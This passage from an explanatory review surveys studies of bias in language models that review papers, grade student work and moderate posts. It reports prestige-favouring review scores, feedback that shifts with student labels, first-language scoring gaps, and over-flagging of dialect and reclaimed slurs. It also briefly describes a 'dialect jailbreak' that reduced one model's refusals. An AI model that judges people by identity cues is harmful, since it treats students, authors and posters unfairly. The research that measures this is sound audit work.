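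### Ten papers reviewed 402,500 times

Howell and colleagues used a narrower design with many more repeats. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from the physical, biological and social sciences under 40 invented names, which signalled gender and race. Each invented author worked at Harvard, Stanford, or a much less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California, so the country stayed constant, unlike in the nine-model test. As an editor, the model scored each paper's quality and decided whether to desk-reject it. As a reviewer, it scored the paper, wrote comments and could recommend rejection. Repeating every combination 50 times and adding 500 blind runs for each of the five questions produced 402,500 responses.

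For a white man at Harvard or Stanford, the reference group in the regression, showing the author instead of keeping him anonymous lowered the rate of recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7 percent. For a white man at one of the other two universities, the regression implies a drop of about 1.2 points.

The drop is less certain than the published margin of error suggests. The blind rejection rate of 8.2 percent comes from only 500 runs, so chance could easily move it by a point or two. The researchers calculated the margin by grouping runs by author name, which is unreliable when one side of the comparison is a single group, as the blind runs are. The comparisons between named authors don't have this problem, because each side has tens of thousands of runs.

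A low-prestige university affiliation lowered the editor's quality scores by 1.0 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent. Both drops are less than one point, as the average scores were about 82 and 72 out of 100. The editor's scores fell in every field, by 0.5 percent in the physical sciences, 1.1 percent in the biological sciences and 1.7 percent in the social sciences. All three drops remain statistically significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests, which is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. Among the reviewer's scores, only the 0.5 percent drop in the physical sciences remains significant.

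The effect on rejections is weaker. A low-prestige university raised them by 0.5 points overall, with a p-value of 0.045, which would not be significant after correcting for even two tests. The effect is weak partly because the papers were good enough for PNAS, so few were close to rejection. Among weaker submissions, a one-point difference in score might change more decisions.

One result about women is still significant after correction. University prestige affected their rejections more than men's. Compared with men at the same kind of university, women received 0.6 points more rejections at the low-prestige universities and 1.0 point fewer at Harvard and Stanford. Neither difference is significant alone, but the 1.6-point contrast between them is. The reviewer's quality scores show the same pattern. Combined with the overall prestige effect of 0.5 points, the contrast implies that moving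 from a high-prestige to a low-prestige university raised rejections by about 1.3 points for women and lowered them slightly for men. This doesn't establish that the model treated women at low-prestige universities worse than men there.

Gender and race changed quality scores by 0.3 percent or less overall. A few small penalties for women and Black authors remained statistically significant after correction, but none involved rejections.

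### Famous economists

To test the effect of real reputations, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made 27 versions of each of 330 published economics papers: 20 with an author's name, six with a university, and one with neither. The names belonged to five leading male economists, five leading female economists, and ten invented people. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated each version from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

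GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the names of famous male authors than when they carried no name. Gemma and Llama also favoured famous authors, but Claude did not. All four models rated papers higher when they were attributed to MIT or Harvard than when they had no author information. Gemma also gave lower ratings to papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa.

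The three models that favoured famous authors rated the leading women significantly lower than the leading men. This gap may not be gender bias, because the invented names, male or female, made no detectable difference compared with no name. The leading men may be better known than the leading women, or appear more often in the training text. A test would have to match the men and women on citations to separate fame from gender.

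### Newer models

These models are all from 2024 or early 2025. Zhao and colleagues tested three newer Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two newer GPT models (5.5 and 5.6 Sol), whose developers have since released others. They used 600 submissions to ICLR 2026 and, instead of giving a name or university, described the author as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", a mid-career researcher, or a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

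Of the five models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol gave higher ratings to the famous author than to the less established one, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference for Claude Opus 5 was 0.5 points, which is equivalent to one paper in four moving up a step, since the scale moves in steps of two. The article gives the average across the models as 0.32 points in one place and 0.18 in another, for what appears to be the same set-up.

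The preference for reputation therefore persists in models from 2026, at least when the prompt states the reputation openly. These models might not react to the name of a university, which is a subtler cue.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested the effect of author affiliation and found none. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no author named, 7.44 with a prestigious university and 7.38 with an obscure one. Pixtral's scores were just as close.

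This is only weak evidence against a prestige effect. The obscure universities were fictitious, so the models could not have learned anything about them. The models also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, so their scores couldn't be expected to change much with the author either. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to clear rejections and 6.8 to clear acceptances, but when the two models saw only the text, their averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2.

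### Why prestige effects are steadier than gender effects

The most likely explanation is that developers train models to avoid gender bias but not prestige bias. Howell and colleagues suggest this, and some of their results fit. They asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same authors. It gave tenure to 54.6 percent of the men and 31.1 percent of the women, a much wider gap than the real one among US faculty, which is 53.7 against 40.8 percent. If GPT-4o-mini has similar associations, they had little effect on its reviews. Post-training may have limited their effect, but so may the text of the paper, which gave the model better evidence to judge by.

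The training text probably contributes too. People openly treat a famous university as a recommendation, and human reviewers favor famous authors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who sent one finance paper to thousands of potential reviewers. When the paper carried a Nobel laureate's name, 22.6 percent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 65.4 percent when it carried the name of a little-known co-author. The evidence for a gender effect is much weaker. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that gender did not contribute substantially to differences in human review scores. A model that learned from such reviews would pick up a consistent preference for prestige but not for either gender.

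The gender cue is also weaker than the university cue, because the prompt states the university outright while the model has to infer gender from a first name. An experiment that stated the author's gender as plainly as the university would show how much this difference affects the results.

Models do not favour high status in every academic task. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paper, dataset or CV with only one person. Most of the models chose a PhD candidate over a tenured professor. Models seem to respond to need when asked who should get help and to reputation when asked how good a paper is.

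### Whether prestige is evidence of quality

A defender of the models could argue that prestige is useful information, because papers from leading universities may be better on average and a reviewer can't check everything in a manuscript, such as whether the authors ran the experiments as described. Suppose papers from one university deserve a 6 on average and papers from another a 5. A reviewer who gives 90 percent weight to the text and 10 percent to the university's average would rate identical papers from the two universities 0.1 points apart.

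Howell and colleagues reply that prestige carried no information in their experiment because the text was identical. That is true, but only because the researchers assigned the universities at random, and the model had no information about the random assignment. The experiment shows that the model uses prestige as a cue, but whether it should do so requires a separate argument.

One way to test the defence is to vary how much of the paper the model reads, since a model that has read more should need the author's reputation less. When Zhao and colleagues gave their models only the abstract, the average gap between the most and least established authors was 0.39 points. It fell to 0.32 when they added the introduction and stayed there when they included the full main text. Either the models learned little from the remaining pages, or they learned more but did not reduce the weight they gave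 to reputation.

The first possibility is plausible for some models. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into manuscripts, and the two models found only 12 percent of them when asked for an ordinary review. A reviewer who can't tell whether a paper is sound has more reason to rely on the author's reputation, but that reviewer's score is also less useful to the editor.

Even if prestige predicts quality, the venue decides whether reviewers may use it, and double-blind conferences have ruled it out. At a single-blind journal, the editor can see the author's university and may already be taking it into account. If the model's score also reflects the university, the editor may unknowingly count it twice.

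## Grading student work: scores and written feedback

A teacher can ask a model to score a student's essay, to write comments that help the student revise, or to do both. An unfair score can lower the student's grade or keep them off a course. If the comments are unfair, two students who wrote the same essay can learn different things from the feedback, even if their scores match.

Identity cues reach the model through the prompt and through the essay itself. The prompt may describe the student because the teacher typed in some background or the school's software added it. Lena Phalen, who studies AI feedback at Stanford, told Education Week (2026) that researchers don't know what student information these tools can access once schools connect the tools to their other systems. The essay's grammar, vocabulary and subject matter also contain cues, and a school can't remove those without changing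 the work it is grading.

### Comments for a student the prompt describes

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. The researchers prompted GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models to act as an English teacher and comment on passages from each essay. They then added one sentence to the prompt, such as "The student is Asian", and had the models comment on the same essay again.

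They compared how often each word appeared in the two sets of comments. The table gives some of the words with statistically significant differences.

| Description of the student | Compared with | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | spelling, error, unclear | compelling, potential, strengthen |
| English language learner | No description | vocabulary, tense, apostrophe | evidence, argument, reasoning |
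| Learning disability | No description | simpler, shorter, let's | analysis, reasoning, vague |
| Black | White | powerful, systemic, experience | evidence, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English | evidence, counterargument, error |
| Asian | White | respect, education, polished | evidence, confusing, vague |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, wonderful | data, specific, contradict |
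| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love | nuanced, structure, academic |

Some comments were absurd. GPT-4o told an Asian student to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect", and GPT-3.5 suggested that a Black student write about how community service could empower "young Black leaders". The differences were usually subtler. White students more often got requests for evidence from the article, while Black students more often got praise for a powerful personal story. Requests for evidence teach students more about how to argue, though the praise sounds kinder. Research has found that human teachers also give extra praise and withhold criticism, particularly when white teachers assess minority students and fear appearing racist.

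To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues listed 20 words typical of the comments for each student description and calculated what share of the comments those words made up. The share for the English learner list rose from 4.9 percent when the student was not described to 8.7 percent when the student was described as an English learner. The share for the Black student list rose from 1.0 to 2.9 percent in the same comparison. Part of each rise came from the method, because the researchers had chosen words that were frequent in those same comments. Describing the student as white also raised the share for the Black student list, to 1.4 percent, so any mention of race seems to prompt some talk about identity.

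The instructions probably made the effect larger because they asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which could lead the models to treat the description as a need. When the researchers used names such as Lakisha or Juan instead of descriptions, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The greatest risk is therefore in tools that personalise feedback by adding a student profile to every prompt.

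Some personalisation is reasonable, since a teacher may want to explain grammar differently to someone still learning English. But the essay stayed the same, so the models adapted only to the label. An English learner with good grammar and a weak argument would get more advice about grammar and less about the argument. A student's race doesn't indicate what their essay needs.

### Gendered words and named students

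Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, put the gender cue in the essay itself. They took 300 student essays with male words and 300 with female words, then swapped those words using a list of 192 pairs, such as "he" and "she". Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, wrote feedback on both versions of each essay. The researchers used an embedding model to measure how much the feedback on the two versions differed.

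Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models, but the reverse change had practically no effect. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation) were 0.26 to 0.29 on one measure of distance and 0.30 to 0.35 on the other. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

Du and colleagues conclude that the models are biased, but feedback also repeats words from the essay. In one assignment about a group called the Seagoing Cowboys, the swap changed the name in an essay to "Seagoing Cowgirls", and GPT-4o mini praised the student's passion for the Seagoing Cowgirls. The new word increases the distance between the two pieces of feedback even if the advice is the same. Keita and colleagues removed copied words from their recommendations for this reason, but Du and colleagues did not do the same with the feedback. If the essays with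 male words depended more on those words, repetition could also explain why the swap had an effect in only one direction.

The control results are also odd. When GPT-5 mini commented twice on the same unchanged essays, the average distance between its comments was 0.161, the same as for comments paired at random. Two comments on one essay about driverless cars should be much closer to each other than to a comment on an essay about Venus. The calculation probably didn't pair comments on the same essay, so the effect sizes are weak evidence of how much any one student's feedback would change.

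Another test used the same essays but varied whether the prompt described the student as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. The two DeepSeek models and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no detectable difference between John and Emily. The difference was small for GPT-5 mini (effect size 0.20), medium for GPT-4o mini (about 0.6) and large for the much older Llama 3 8B (1.1 to 1.2).

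Du and colleagues describe the comments for Emily as warmer but more controlling, with instructions such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while John got suggestions beginning "You could". The word counts support this only weakly. On their measure of language that leaves the choice to the student, GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, so Emily's feedback was closer to John's than Alex's was.

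### Scores when the prompt describes the author

An early experiment by Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical student writing with different descriptions of the student. Stating the student's race raised scores compared with giving no description. Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, considers the experiment clear evidence of racial bias, but the scores for Black and white students differed significantly only when the description implied race instead of naming it. Such hints can also suggest income, so the model may have reacted partly to class. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reports that the order of the prompts also mattered, which is another reason to send each version of a text as a separate request.

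In *GenAI is racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) later put the hint about race in the writing itself, using two pieces about preparing to study that were identical except that one mentioned rap and the other classical music. The researchers attribute the difference in scores to racial bias, although a model might also associate classical music with concentration. In a more direct example from *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grader's essay a higher score when the prompt described the student as "White" rather than "Black". The example uses only one essay, so the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

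*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether an author's record changes the score, using scientific abstracts instead of student essays. Four models rated 500 abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as clarity and grammar, then rated each abstract again with an invented CV, either impressive or unimpressive. In a separate test with 1,000 abstracts, the researchers added the name of a famous scientist.

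An impressive CV had no significant effect on scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Mixtral 8x7B, but raised some scores from the two Llama 3 models. An unimpressive CV lowered scores more widely, and most strongly for Claude and Mixtral. Only the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, showed no significant drop. Famous names also affected scores, but less widely. If student essays work the same way, mentioning a student's poor past grades could lower a score more than listing prizes would raise it.

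However, the models gave so many abstracts the top score that increases were hard to detect. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore looked for increases among the tenth of abstracts with the lowest original scores, and for decreases among the tenth with the highest. This makes an effect too easy to find, because some of the lowest scores are low by accident and almost any change to the prompt will tend to raise them. A third CV that revealed nothing about the author's ability would have shown how much of the change came from selecting abstracts with extreme scores.

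Human graders can also be biased, so their grades are not a neutral standard. Quinn (2022) cites decades of research in which teachers gave racially biased evaluations of student work. In Quinn's own experiment, teachers graded identical second-grade writing presented as the work of either a Black or a white student. Quinn recommends standardised rubrics to reduce the bias.

### Writing style and the purpose of the grade

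In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested how writing style affects scores. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In one algebra answer, the informal version began "u gotta subtract 5", and the non-native version included "2x is becoming 8". Two open models scored the answers from 1 to 10 and were told not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

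The essays lost points anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six drops are statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language has a very large effect size (4.25) because nearly every essay lost about two points. In programming, the changes made almost no difference. In mathematics, the only significant result was Qwen's 0.40-point drop for non-native phrasing.

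The contrast probably arises because a model can check whether *x* = 4 however the student words it, but has no comparable check for the strength of an argument, so the wording has more influence. The mathematics answers were also all correct. Style might matter more in a half-finished proof, which leaves more to the grader's judgement.

Whether a penalty for style is a bias depends on what the grade is meant to measure. A test of English as a foreign language measures grammar and phrasing, so a student who writes "2x is becoming 8" should lose points. In mathematics, the same phrasing reflects the student's background rather than their grasp of algebra. A history essay falls in between, because the school may want to teach formal prose as well as check whether the student understands the causes of a war. If the teacher asks for only one score, nobody can tell how much of a low mark is for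 the history and how much is for the English.

Jadhav and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the models to grade only the content, so by that standard the penalties are errors. But rewriting an essay in slang can make its argument less precise, and the researchers did not have independent graders confirm that the content stayed the same. Some of the 1.90-point penalty may therefore be a fair response to a weaker essay.

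### Second-language writers

Real essays by second-language writers avoid artificial rewriting, but they rule out a paired test, because nobody can write the same essay with a different first language. Researchers instead compare the model's scores with human scores. Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues (2023) did this at the language-learning company Duolingo with short essays by English learners, and found no significant difference in GPT-4's bias by gender or first language.

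Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked whether GPT-4o could infer a student's background from an essay, and whether this was linked to its scoring errors. They used about 5,600 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only about 8 percent of the essays, but it guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for almost all of them. Those native-speaker guesses were right about 82 percent of the time, but about 90 percent of the students were native speakers, so always guessing "native" would have been more accurate. GPT-4o did better than that only on the topic with the most second-language writers, where it was right 86 percent of the time and always guessing "native" would have been right 75 percent of the time.

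When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's language background, its scores on a six-point scale were 0.21 points further from the human scores for second-language writers than for native speakers. When it had not, the difference was close to zero. This doesn't show that recognising a second-language writer causes the errors, because the writers it recognises probably have the most unusual English, and their essays may be harder to score. It is unclear from the article whether the errors raised or lowered these students' scores. Differences by gender were minimal.

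Researchers at ETS, which runs the TOEFL English test, compared GPT-4o with human graders on more than 13,000 essays. ETS did not use the model's scores in any test. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o marked down Asian American students more than any other group. Such a gap can arise even if signs of identity don't affect the model's scores, because a model that rarely gives top marks takes the most points from whichever group wrote the best essays.

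*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest comparison by first language. It covers 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of eleven languages. At least two trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 5, and ETS published the result as a low, medium or high band. Gayed scored the essays with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, after training it further on 480 other essays with human scores. The model's instructions did not mention the writer's first language.

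The model put 78 percent of the essays in the same band as the human raters. But within every band, it gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher scores than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. When humans had placed an essay in the high band, the model agreed about 79 percent of the time for the European group and 56 percent of the time for the East Asian group.

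The extra training does not seem to be the cause. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the 480 training essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed considers two other explanations. The model may react to features of the writing that should not affect the grade, or the European group's essays may be better than others in the same band, a difference that the broad bands would hide.

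The article's figures suggest that real differences in essay quality explain at least part of the gap. Human raters put 61 percent of German speakers' essays in the high band, but 17 percent of Japanese speakers'. A group with more strong writers will usually have somewhat better essays within each band too. Ranking the eleven languages by how generously the model scored them within the bands gives almost the same order as ranking them by their share of high-band essays, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. But a model that recognised a writer's first language and relied on that group's average would produce the same pattern. The raters' original half-point scores could help separate the two explanations, but ETS has released only the bands.

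If even part of the gap is bias, it matters most near the boundaries between score bands. An essay that deserves a 4.0, the lowest score in the high band, drops to the medium band if the model gives it a 3.5 because of the writer's first language. Suppose that, of 100 such students, 40 deserve a 4.0, 35 a 4.5 and 25 a 5.0. The model scores in half-point steps, so an average penalty of 0.30 means that 60 of them lose half a point. If the penalty falls evenly across the three scores, 24 of those 60 drop from a 4.0 to the medium band, and the other 36 stay in the high band. A university that required the high band would turn away 24 qualified applicants.

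## Content moderation: group labels, dialect and reclaimed slurs

A social media platform judges enormous numbers of short posts by people it knows little about. It can mistakenly remove an acceptable post or leave an abusive one up.

### From a post to a decision

A moderation system applies a policy to a post and returns a label, a score or a decision to remove the post. Older systems, such as Perspective API, learn what to flag from posts that people have labelled. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company. It scores each post, and the platform chooses the score above which it acts, for example by deleting the post or sending it to a human moderator. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day in 2021.

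Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how platforms are turning to language models that are given a written policy. Google's ShieldGemma takes a post and a policy and calculates the probability that the post violates the policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels the post safe or unsafe and assigns unsafe posts to one of 14 categories of harm. A platform can also put its policy in the prompt of a general model such as GPT-4o and ask for a decision with reasons.

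Identity can affect a moderation decision through three cues, and each tends to cause a different error. If a post names a group, the model may base its decision on the name instead of what the post says about the group. If a post is in a dialect, the model may penalise the writer whatever the subject. The third cue is any information the system provides about the speaker or the target. This matters most for reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group also use among themselves.

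### Harmless posts that name a group

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 how a group's name can become a false signal of toxicity. When the name appears disproportionately often in abusive training examples, the classifier learns to flag harmless sentences that contain it. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity scorer. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

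Moderation classifiers still flag harmless texts about gay people as hateful. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a test of detectors on texts written by language models. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, so 85 percent of its flags were mistakes. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome". All but one of the detectors did badly on texts about gay people.

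Hartmann and colleagues found similar failures when they tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 of them were hateful, which is about as accurate as flagging all 400.

General language models now do much better on short test sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck, a published set of such sentences. They filled each of 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The design is a paired test with seven versions of each sentence instead of two. In September 2026 they ran the templates and the rest of HateCheck through four models from Chinese developers. Each model's average accuracy on hateful and harmless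 sentences was between 95 and 97 percent.

One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6 percent for any other group. Part of this gap arose because 8 of the 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates that all seven groups share, GLM's false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the other groups, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Most of the other differences in false positives also shrank towards zero on these templates.

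So these models rarely flag a harmless sentence just because it names a group. But real posts are messier than HateCheck's template sentences, and the models may have seen HateCheck in training because it has been public since 2021. The models also had trouble with sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 such sentences, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. In practice, they would affect people who reply to abuse.

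### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a platform tests its system on 1,000 posts that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B, and human reviewers have judged 900 posts in each set acceptable and 100 harmful.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Harmful posts missed | 10 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
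| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 90 of 180 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |

The system makes 100 mistakes for each group, so its accuracy is the same for both. But the false-positive gap, the difference in how often it wrongly flags acceptable posts, is 5 percentage points. People who write about group A lose twice as many acceptable posts as people who write about group B, even if some later win an appeal. Meanwhile, more than half of the harmful posts about group B stay up.

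Checking the removed posts would not reveal the difference either, since in each group, half of the removals are wrong. The platform also needs people to review a random sample of the posts the system did not remove.

### Dialect

2019 research found that hate-speech classifiers also penalise African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in every one. The people who label the tweets are part of the cause. In a 2022 study, labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

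The bias persists in at least one widely used classifier, toxic-bert. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that it gave texts in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high, on average, as texts in standard American English. As in hiring, the higher score changes the decision only for posts near the platform's threshold.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found dialect prejudice in language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard English, then asked the models to associate the writers with adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences. The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes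 the experiment.

When the prompt stated the author's race, the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans. This contrast was strongest in the models trained with human feedback. The training seems to have changed how the models respond to racial labels but not how they respond to the dialect.

Harvey and colleagues doubt that the tweets differed only in dialect. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions and were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. They also removed swearing without being asked, and in over 10 percent of pairs the original contained more swear words than the standard version. Part of the effect may come from formality or profanity. A moderation test would have to control for both, since a platform may restrict swearing but has no reason to restrict a dialect.

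A German study avoids most of this problem. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations that a native speaker had checked. Ten models then had to make choices about the two writers, such as which one to send to a job-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which to one hiring farmworkers. GPT-5 mini made the stereotyped choice about education in more than 95 percent of cases when it saw only the passages. Standard German with random typing errors and wrong words produced less bias than dialect did on nearly every trait, so the models were not simply treating dialect as bad spelling.

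The forced choice between two writers probably accounts for much of the effect's size, as it did with the labelled passages by Queneau and GPT-4.

Bui and colleagues also tried describing a writer as someone who "writes in Bavarian" instead of showing a passage in the dialect. In the decision task, the two methods differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and in 88 percent of those, naming the dialect produced more bias than showing it. This looks like the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues found, but they named a race rather than a dialect, and developers have put much more effort into preventing bias about race than about German dialects. If that explains the difference, naming a group leads to milder judgements than showing its dialect only where developers have trained models to avoid bias about that group.

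In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how a user's dialect and stated identity affect chatbot answers. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. The user either claimed an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive") or gave the instruction in a dialect. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for a user who claimed to be Black than for one who claimed to be white. The failures nearly disappeared when the user wrote in African American English, an effect the researchers call a "dialect jailbreak". The other model, from the Qwen family, never refused.

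In their counts, Gemma evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the user wrote in African American English, and 95 times in standard English with no profile. These counts suggest a simpler explanation for most of the drop, which is that the profile was left out. The dialect did not lower the number any further. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures across all conditions were outright refusals, so the result is weak evidence about safety filters. The difference between the claimed identities does come from a paired comparison, because only one word changed.

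These three experiments show that models judge or treat people differently because of dialect or a stated identity. That is a good reason to suspect unequal moderation, but none of the experiments had a model moderate posts, and the direct evidence of unequal flagging comes from older classifiers. Bias in classifiers and bias in language models may also be connected. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text. The dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. A biased filter can therefore leave the next model with fewer examples of how people use the dialect.

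### Reclaimed slurs

People often use reclaimed slurs to express pride or friendship. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked members of the affected communities how moderation should treat posts that contain these words. They collected 300 English texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the insult for gay men) and the b-word. Twenty-one Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators each judged the texts for one slur. The annotators said whether a moderation system should report each text as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and then if the author did not.

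The annotators often disagreed. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high.

| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
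| Report it if the author does not? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Even when the researchers combined the two kinds of reclaimed use, all annotators agreed on only 11 to 13 percent of the texts. The negative alpha for the n-word could be misleading, because alpha can be close to zero even when annotators mostly agree. This could happen if nearly all of them would report nearly every use by an outsider, since alpha corrects for the agreement that such lopsided answers produce by chance.

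The researchers recruited annotators through networks for people who work in AI, so the annotators don't represent their communities, and only a handful annotated each slur. Even this narrow group disagreed, so a platform is unlikely to get one correct answer by asking a few community members.

The researchers then compared these judgements with Perspective's score for attacks on identity, which runs from 0 to 1. For each text, they took the difference between this score and the share of annotators who would report the text. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective had scored every one of these texts at 0.40 or higher. For the f-word, the differences were 0.31 and 0.30, and for the b-word 0.18 and 0.22. Perspective's scores for the n-word were therefore much closer to the annotators' judgements when the author was not Black. Perspective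 also made errors unrelated to reclaiming, such as giving a high score to a post about smoking that used the British slang word for cigarettes.

In November, Chance and Chang used the same 300 texts to audit eight newer systems, with Perspective as a baseline. Four were general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four were built for moderation. They compared the systems' decisions with the annotators' majority view of whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04.

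About 59 percent of the texts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every text as reclaimed would be right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the prompt defined the two kinds of use. WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged all the reclaimed uses. This is a poor measure of how well it does its intended job, but a platform that used it to moderate ordinary posts would block all of these texts.

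Adding definitions improved GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma improved the most after the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. But it mainly became more lenient. For the n-word, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and by 0.13 for derogatory ones. A change like that keeps more acceptable posts up but also lets more abuse through.

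The low agreement is only partly due to the models. A majority vote among people who disagree is an uncertain standard, and most of the models are from 2024. The annotators' instructions for judging reclaimed use also told them to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not give the models this information. The longer prompt added it together with the definitions, so the improvement in some models may come partly from knowing about the speaker.

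### When hiding the speaker makes the error worse

Employers have no legitimate use for the race that a name suggests, so they can remove names from applications without losing relevant information. In moderation, however, the speaker's identity can change the meaning of a post that contains a slur.

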